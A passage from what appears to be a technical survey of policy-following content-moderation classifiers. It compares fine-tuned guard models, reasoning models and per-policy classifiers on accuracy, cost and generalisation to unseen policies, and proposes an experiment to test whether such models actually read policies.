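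The checking appears to be essential. In an ablation, accuracy on human-curated test examples was 85% with the debate, 58% with no checking, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. But the advocate and both judges are the same model, GPT-5-mini, with different instructions, so the judges may make the same mistake, as SafetyKit's two passes could for CoPE.

### How well does it work?

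Mazza and Levi made 1,000 examples for each of four tasks and fine-tuned several models on them. Two tasks each use a single rule from DynaGuard's test set, one about repeated messages and the other about employees' locations. The third task is to check whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions, and the fourth is to detect health advice. The table gives percent accuracy on the human-curated test examples.

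| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 93 | 85 | 92 | 85 | 89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 92 | 80 | 87 | 79 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89 | 77 | 87 | 75 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, not fine-tuned | 52 | 70 | 52 | 80 | 64 |

Fine-tuning turned GPT-4.1-nano from a poor classifier into the best in the table. Even the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on every task. The best fine-tuned model led GPT-5-mini by 16 points on health advice, but by at most 2 points on three other tasks, which is well within the margin of error for test sets of 112 to 164 examples. GPT-5-mini also wrote and checked the training data, so the method mostly transferred a larger model's judgement to a smaller one.

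The test may understate what gpt-oss-safeguard can do. Mazza and Levi didn't try the 120b version, and the repetition and privacy policies were a single sentence each, whereas OpenAI recommends definitions and several borderline examples. Mazza and Levi also work for Plurai, which has an interest in custom guard models. Because two of the tasks had only one rule each, the results provide little evidence about policies in which one clause modifies another.

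In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) at the guardrail company Dynamo AI trained one small classifier for each of DynaGuardrail's four policies, using up to 5,000 synthetic examples. They also trained a shared model on a million examples covering 251,000 synthetic policies, then tuned it for each of the four policies with fewer than 1,000 examples. The shared model's F1 averaged 88.5, compared with 84.0 for GPT-4o. The paper reports an average of 87.3 for the separate classifiers, although the four scores it lists average 86.2.

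So even a developer who wants a classifier for one policy may benefit from starting with many. The gain may be smaller than it appears, though. The shared model's training inputs included written explanations, some of which begin by stating that a prompt is unsafe. It isn't clear whether the test inputs also included these explanations, which would have revealed the answer.

OpenAI reports that dedicated classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard model, and it recommends considering one for more complex risks. It gives no figures, but it has little reason to understate its own product's performance.

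### Choosing between them

| | Policy-reading classifier without reasoning | Reasoning model | One classifier per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Good on policies like those in training | Often better with exceptions and unusual norms | Probably best on its own policy |
| **Delay per item** | Under 0.2 s (CoPE-A) | 0.05 s to 8.4 s | About 0.02 s (O'Neill and colleagues) |
| **Running cost** | Low | High | Lowest, but each policy needs its own model |
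| **Policy change** | Edit the text and retest | Edit the text and retest | Make new examples, retrain and retest |

The timings come from different models and hardware, so only the large differences are informative. Mazza and Levi claim that their small models are faster and cheaper to run, but they didn't measure speed or cost.

Which option is cheaper depends on how many posts the classifier judges between policy changes. Suppose that making 1,000 examples takes 5,000 calls to a language model at 500 tokens each, or 2.5 million tokens. A reasoning model that writes 300 tokens per post, the average length of the full reasoning in Sreedhar and colleagues' training data, would use as many on about 8,300 posts. A large platform receives that many in minutes, so it can afford to make a new dataset for every policy change. A forum with 100 posts a day would need almost three months, and its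 moderators may well have changed the policy by then. (This ignores the cost of training and any difference in price between the models.)

Because most posts break no rule, a platform may also have to limit false alarms to about 1% of acceptable posts. At that rate, Na's small classifier caught 44.8% of harmful content, while a reasoning guard model caught only 10.1%. The reasoning model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, which left little room to adjust the threshold. That test used a fixed taxonomy, but a customer of any reasoning model should check for the same problem.

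A dedicated classifier suits a stable policy with heavy traffic, such as a large platform's rule against spam. A reasoning model suits new or frequently changing rules, policies full of exceptions, and appeals, where a few seconds' delay hardly matters. A classifier that reads the policy and answers immediately suits a company that has to moderate content quickly under the policies of hundreds of customers. Of the three, it depends most on perturbed training data, because it has no written reasoning to help it connect a clause of the policy with a detail of the post.

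A platform can also combine small classifiers with a reasoning model. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and has Safety Reasoner review only that. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. Another drawback is that the first classifier doesn't take the policy as input. If the gaming forum's filter detects cheating and insults, and the moderators add a rule against spoilers, the reasoning model can apply the new rule, but the filter won't send it any spoilers.

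## How well does the skill carry over to truly new policies?

Researchers usually call a policy "unseen" if it was absent from training, even when it differs from a training policy by a single clause. A customer with an unusual policy needs to know more than that. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on many short lists of forum rules about cheating, insults and spoilers. A test can then be new in at least six ways:

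| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the content | A new post, under rules from the training set |
| A variant of a known policy | The rule on insults, without its exception for quotations |
| Rules in a known subject | A rule against accusing other members of cheating |
| The subject | A rule against giving medical advice |
| The document's form or language | Ten pages of legal prose, or a policy in Korean |
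| The norm | A comedy forum that allows insults and prohibits compliments |

The rows run roughly from easy to hard, and a policy can be new in several of these ways at once. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions between new policies, new subjects and new formats. It counts a test as "policy-unseen" if the main training data didn't use the test's policy, though that data may have used a similar one.

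### Where the experiments fall

Most of the evidence concerns the first three rows. When only the content was new, PolicyShiftGuard-7B had an F1 of 86.8. On new variants, CoPE-A scored 91 on hate speech. PolicyShiftGuard-7B had a paired flip score of 70.4 on held-out policies, several of which differed from a training policy by one item. DynaGuard-8B did much worse on variants with the violated rule deleted, changing only 36% of its verdicts to "safe". For new rules in a known subject, DynaGuard-8B had an F1 of 73.1 on a test set that shares no rules with its training data.

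There is less evidence on whether the skill carries over to new subjects. Training on synthetic business policies raised Qwen3-4B's F1 on WildGuard's ordinary harms from 41.0 to 68.0. DynaGuard correctly classified 78% of answers to formatting instructions in the IFEval test.

Results on new forms of policy document are mixed. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7 on another team's image policies, compared with 48.7 for its base model. But on *SafePyramid*'s text policies, DynaGuard-8B listed exactly the right violations for only 6.5% of conversations when the rules were separate, and for almost none once the policies had exceptions.

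Sreedhar and colleagues report the best training result for policies that contradict ordinary norms. Adding conversations with varied instructions to the training data raised their one-sentence reasoning model's F1 on the CoSA test from 0.837 to 0.867. The judges in Alloula and colleagues' steerability tests made only about a third of the changes they should have, but most of those judges were general-purpose models.

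The six rows contain few rules that a platform really uses. Llama Guard gained only 0.01 from OpenAI's categories, and Bluesky's full policy didn't close its gap with the general-purpose model. Neither result is much evidence about newer classifiers that trained on thousands of varied policies.

### What happens when a developer adds policies to the training data?

Pham and colleagues ran a small experiment relevant to how well the skill carries over to a new subject. They trained a guard model, UniGuard-0.6B, on 1,000 safety cases with no custom policies. They rewrote each case in several formats, such as a user's message, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. They then trained a second version with extra data generated from the training policies of PolicyGuardBench. In that benchmark, a model reads a log of an agent's actions and a written policy, then judges whether the agent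 broke the policy.

The additional data raised F1 on PolicyGuardBench from 64.8 to 70.3. Pham and colleagues attribute this gain to the benchmark's training and test policies coming from the same domain. F1 rose only from 74.9 to 75.3 on DynaBench, which covers business chatbots, and from 66.4 to 66.5 on ATBench. ATBench tests agent logs for general safety and has no custom policies, so only DynaBench tests whether training on one kind of policy helps with another, and its small gain suggests that such training hardly helps.

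Even that gain may not come from reading policies better. The second version had more training data as well as more policies, and the new examples may have taught it what PolicyGuardBench's logs look like. Format matters a lot on this benchmark. When Pham and colleagues removed the training that teaches the model to recognise the same case in different formats, F1 fell by 27 points, about five times the second version's gain.

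The comparison with other models raises doubts about DynaBench too:

| Model | PolicyGuardBench F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UniGuard-0.6B | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard-0.6B with added policies | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-4B each do well on their own team's benchmark (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, respectively) and about 16 points worse on the other's. This looks like specialisation, but UniGuard, which was trained without custom policies, and Qwen3Guard, an ordinary guard model, both nearly match DynaGuard on DynaBench. Either these models can already use a policy in the prompt, or the labels can often be guessed from the dialogues alone. Testing UniGuard with the policies removed would help show which, but the paper's ablations don't include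 that test.

DynaGuard's 59.3 on PolicyGuardBench is also hard to interpret, because a model that flagged every log would score about 60 if 43% of the logs were violations.

Scores for the same model also vary widely between papers. DynaGuard-4B's F1 on PolicyGuardBench is 59.3 here but 77.0 in *LPG*. Its F1 on ATBench is 60.5 here but 89.4 in *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *RePolicy* gave DynaGuard a set of candidate policies, which may have helped. But AgentDoG-4B, a guard model for AI agents, also scored 17 points higher there, so the two teams probably used different test data or scoring. A difference of a few points between a familiar benchmark and an unfamiliar one therefore means little unless the same team measured both in the same way.

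*RePolicy* also tests its model on benchmarks where reading the policy helps little. The model first picks relevant policies from a library and then judges an agent's actions. During training, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers and added decoys. Leaving out these perturbations lowered average F1 on six agent-safety benchmarks only from 88.2 to 87.5. A version that didn't select policies at all still scored 85.8, compared with 58.5 for the base model. Each log in these benchmarks has one fixed label, so a model can do well by learning what dangerous behaviour looks like. Perturbation could still be useful when the label depends on the policy.

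### Rules added later and rules never seen

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, report two easily confused results about new rules. They had GPT-5 extract rules from 17 laws, guidelines and other official documents about AI, in 13 language settings. One rule might require a company to label AI-generated content. They then generated requests and chatbot replies that follow or break each rule, and used the requests to train a classifier, BabelGuard-7B.

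One experiment imitated a change in the law by keeping 10% of the rules out of the first stage of training and introducing them in a second stage. The finished model did about equally well on old and new rules. For both groups, its F1 was 0.97 on simple requests and 0.90 on disguised ones. On chatbot replies, it was 0.66 for old rules and 0.67 for new ones. This shows that a developer can add rules without the model forgetting the old ones. The experiment didn't test unseen rules, because the second stage trained the model on examples of the new ones.

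In a separate test in the paper's appendix, Zhao and colleagues tested the model after its first training stage on rules it hadn't yet trained on, with and without the text of the relevant rule. The table gives F1 averaged over simple requests, disguised requests and chatbot replies, with the finished model's scores for comparison.

| Rules | Without the rule's text | With the rule's text |
|---|---|---|
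| Kept out of training | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Included in training | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Giving BabelGuard the text of a rule it hadn't trained on raised F1 by 14 points. It also cut false alarms on simple requests from 16% to 9%, so the model didn't just become more likely to flag any request when it received a rule. This is good evidence that BabelGuard uses the text. But the model scored higher on rules from training without their text (0.79) than on new rules with their text (0.75), so it evidently learned more from examples of a rule than from the rule's wording.

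Another comparison suggests that training on related rules may not have helped much with new ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which presumably was not trained on BabelSafe, averaged 0.77 on the whole test set when given the relevant rule. BabelGuard scored 0.75 on unseen rules after training on the other 90%. The comparison is approximate because the test items differ. BabelGuard is faster, however, taking about 1.5 seconds per item compared with about 13 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

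The unseen rules may also be less new than they appear. Five of the language settings draw on the EU AI Act, so a rule held out in one language may have counterparts in the other four. If every rule from the Act appears in all five settings and the team held out 10% of all rules independently at random, the chance that all four counterparts of a held-out rule were also held out is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Nearly every held-out rule from the Act would then have at least one near-translation in the training data. The team removed the examples attached to each held-out rule but doesn't mention checking for counterparts in other languages.

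The test also always supplies a relevant rule, and the content alone determines whether the item breaks it. No request appears under both a rule that allows it and a rule that prohibits it. BabelGuard could therefore use a rule as a hint about what to look for without applying its exact terms. Zhao and colleagues don't claim more than this, and describe generalisation to entirely unseen policy frameworks as a separate challenge.

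### Passing a test without seeing the new policy

Some researchers test transfer by training a classifier on several lists of harms and testing it on another. Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test in *PolicyMem* which shows that a good score can be weak evidence of transfer.

Their system turns the description of each policy into a small region of a mathematical space, more precisely an eight-dimensional subspace of a 256-dimensional one. It represents a user's request and the chatbot's reply together as a vector z of length 1, and measures how well they match policy p by

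e_p(z) = ‖U_pᵀz‖²,

where the columns of the matrix U_p are perpendicular directions that span the policy's subspace. The result is between 0 and 1, and a high value suggests that the reply breaks the policy. The highest value over all policies is the "coverage" score.

Bei and colleagues used five public datasets, whose taxonomies contain 77 policies in total. For each dataset in turn, they trained on the other four, removed its policies from the system, and used the coverage score to separate its safe replies from its unsafe ones. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random unsafe reply scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.958 when the system had trained on all five datasets.

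The system scored 0.930 without receiving any of the fifth taxonomy's text, so it must have relied on what the taxonomies have in common. Lists of harms overlap heavily, and a reply that explains how to hurt someone will break a rule in nearly all of them.

The paper includes a theorem that makes this precise. Suppose a new policy would give a reply the score e_new. Let δ be the largest difference that any text could produce between the new policy's score and that of the most similar old policy. Then

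coverage ≥ e_new − δ.

If a reply would score 0.6 under the new policy and δ is 0.2, some old policy must give it at least 0.4. A classifier can therefore detect violations of a new policy by using an old one that resembles it. This doesn't help with the comedy forum, because PolicyMem treats a close match with any policy as evidence of a violation and so apparently can't represent a policy that allows insults.

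Bei and colleagues also tried adding the descriptions of a new taxonomy, Aegis 2.0, without any labelled examples. The resulting system detected unsafe replies 92% as well as one that had also trained on Aegis. They credit the added descriptions, but the previous experiment suggests that the old policies alone might have done nearly as well. A run without the new descriptions would show how much they helped.

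The system was much worse at identifying which of the new policies a reply broke. Its mean average precision, which is 1 if the violated policies always rank at the top, was 0.271. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, scored 0.518 on Aegis when prompted. With 50 labelled examples per new policy, PolicyMem reached 93% of the performance of the system trained on everything. Recognising that a reply is bad evidently carried over much better than matching it to a particular new rule, which requires some understanding of the text.

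CoPE-A's result on Ethos has the same weakness, because guard models with fixed taxonomies scored almost as well on that dataset. A developer who reports a model's score on a new taxonomy should also report its score without the taxonomy's text. BabelGuard's appendix does this, so BabelGuard's 0.75 is more informative than PolicyMem's much higher figure.

### Three explanations of success

A good score on a new policy can come from at least three abilities. The classifier may have learned to read, meaning that it works out what the text prohibits and applies it. It may interpolate, treating the new policy as a mixture of similar ones from training. Or it may rely on shared notions of harm and not need the policy at all. The explanations make different predictions:

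| Test | Reading | Interpolation | Shared notions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the policy | Large drop | Large drop | Hardly any drop |
| Use a distant subject | Small drop | Large drop | Works only for widely recognised harms |
| Allow a recognised harm | Follows the policy | Follows it if training included similar permissions | Ignores the policy |
| Score matched pairs | High throughout | High only near the training policies | Near zero |

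Shared notions of harm explain PolicyMem's result and probably most of *RePolicy*'s, but they can't explain PolicyShiftGuard's flip score of 70.4 or why DynaGuard could often detect whether an answer had followed its formatting instructions.

More of the evidence fits the view that classifiers interpolate between the policies they were trained on. PolicyShiftGuard did well on held-out policies that resembled its training policies, but very badly on the identity-verification policy, which blocks everything except documents. UniGuard's additional policies helped on the benchmark they came from, but barely helped on DynaBench. BabelGuard's F1 was 9 points lower on unseen rules than on familiar ones, even when it was given the text of the rules.

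In some results, the models do seem to be reading the policy, including DynaGuard's results on formatting instructions and the gains on CoSA's unusual policies. But the base model may have had this ability before fine-tuning. General-purpose models routinely follow written instructions, and gpt-oss-safeguard's score on BabelSafe shows that one with further policy training can apply a rule to unfamiliar examples. A developer can credit perturbed or synthetic policies with the ability only after showing that the fine-tuned model does better than its base on the harder kinds of novelty.

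These explanations can all be true of the same model. A classifier might apply short lists of prohibitions as written, interpolate on long legal documents, and fall back on a learned notion of harm for clauses it can't interpret. An average over all test policies would hide these differences.

### An experiment that would separate them

The experiment needs two training sets that differ only in whether the policy changes the label. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 posts near the boundaries of various rules and puts each post in the training set twice, under two different policies.

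- **With label flips:** One policy allows the post and the other prohibits it.
- **Without label flips:** Both policies give the post the same label. The milder half of the posts appear only under policies that allow them, and the harsher half only under policies that prohibit them.

Both sets have 20,000 examples, half of them labelled "prohibited", and they should use the same policies equally often. Each policy should also appear equally often with each label, since a model could otherwise predict the label from the policy alone. A model that ignores the policy would score 50% on the first set, but close to 100% on the second if it can tell mild posts from harsh ones. Giving random posts a fixed label would defeat the purpose of the second set, because severity would no longer predict the label and the model would still have a reason to read the policy.

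The developer then fine-tunes one copy of a model on each set, with the same settings, and keeps a third copy without fine-tuning to measure how much reading ability the base model already had. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether a difference in results between the two training sets is larger than the normal variation between runs.

The test policies should vary in three ways:

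- **Subject.** The training policies might cover cheating, insults and spam, and the held-out ones medical advice and spoilers. Some held-out subjects should have nothing to do with harm, so that a general sense of what is dangerous doesn't help.
- **Document form.** If the training policies are short lists, the held-out ones could include legal prose with definitions many pages away from the rules, and a policy that lists what it allows and blocks everything else. Real community rules belong here too, because their authors didn't write them for a classifier.
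- **Norm.** Half the policies follow ordinary norms. The other half reverse one, for example by allowing insults or prohibiting compliments.

Combining familiar or new subjects, familiar or new forms, and ordinary or reversed norms gives eight groups of test policies. If the models do badly on legal prose about medical advice, their results on the other groups show whether the subject or the form caused the trouble. The training data must not include edited or translated versions of any test policy.

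Every test post should appear in a matched pair, so that the developer can calculate a paired flip score for each group. The developer needs about 350 pairs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 60% and 70%. The pairs should come from dozens of policies in each group, because errors can cluster on a single policy, as PolicyShiftGuard's did on identity verification.

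One more comparison targets interpolation directly. For each held-out policy, the developer finds the training policy that agrees with it on the most test posts, then scores the posts on which the two agree separately from those on which they disagree. Suppose they agree on 90% of posts. A model that simply applies the old policy and a model that reads the new one but makes random mistakes on 10% of posts will both have an accuracy of 90%:

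| Model | All posts | Old and new policy agree | Old and new policy disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the old policy | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads, with random mistakes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

This comparison needs no new training, so the teams behind CoPE and PolicyShiftGuard could run it on their existing models and held-out policies.

If training with label flips improves the paired flip score on new subjects and forms as well as familiar ones, the model has learned to read policies in a way that transfers. A gain limited to familiar subjects and forms would point to interpolation. If neither fine-tuned copy beats the base model on new subjects and forms, a developer might do better to choose a stronger base model than to write more policies. If the copy trained with flips does well except under policies that allow insults, it can read policies but still has a safety prior that leads it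 to flag insults even when they are allowed.
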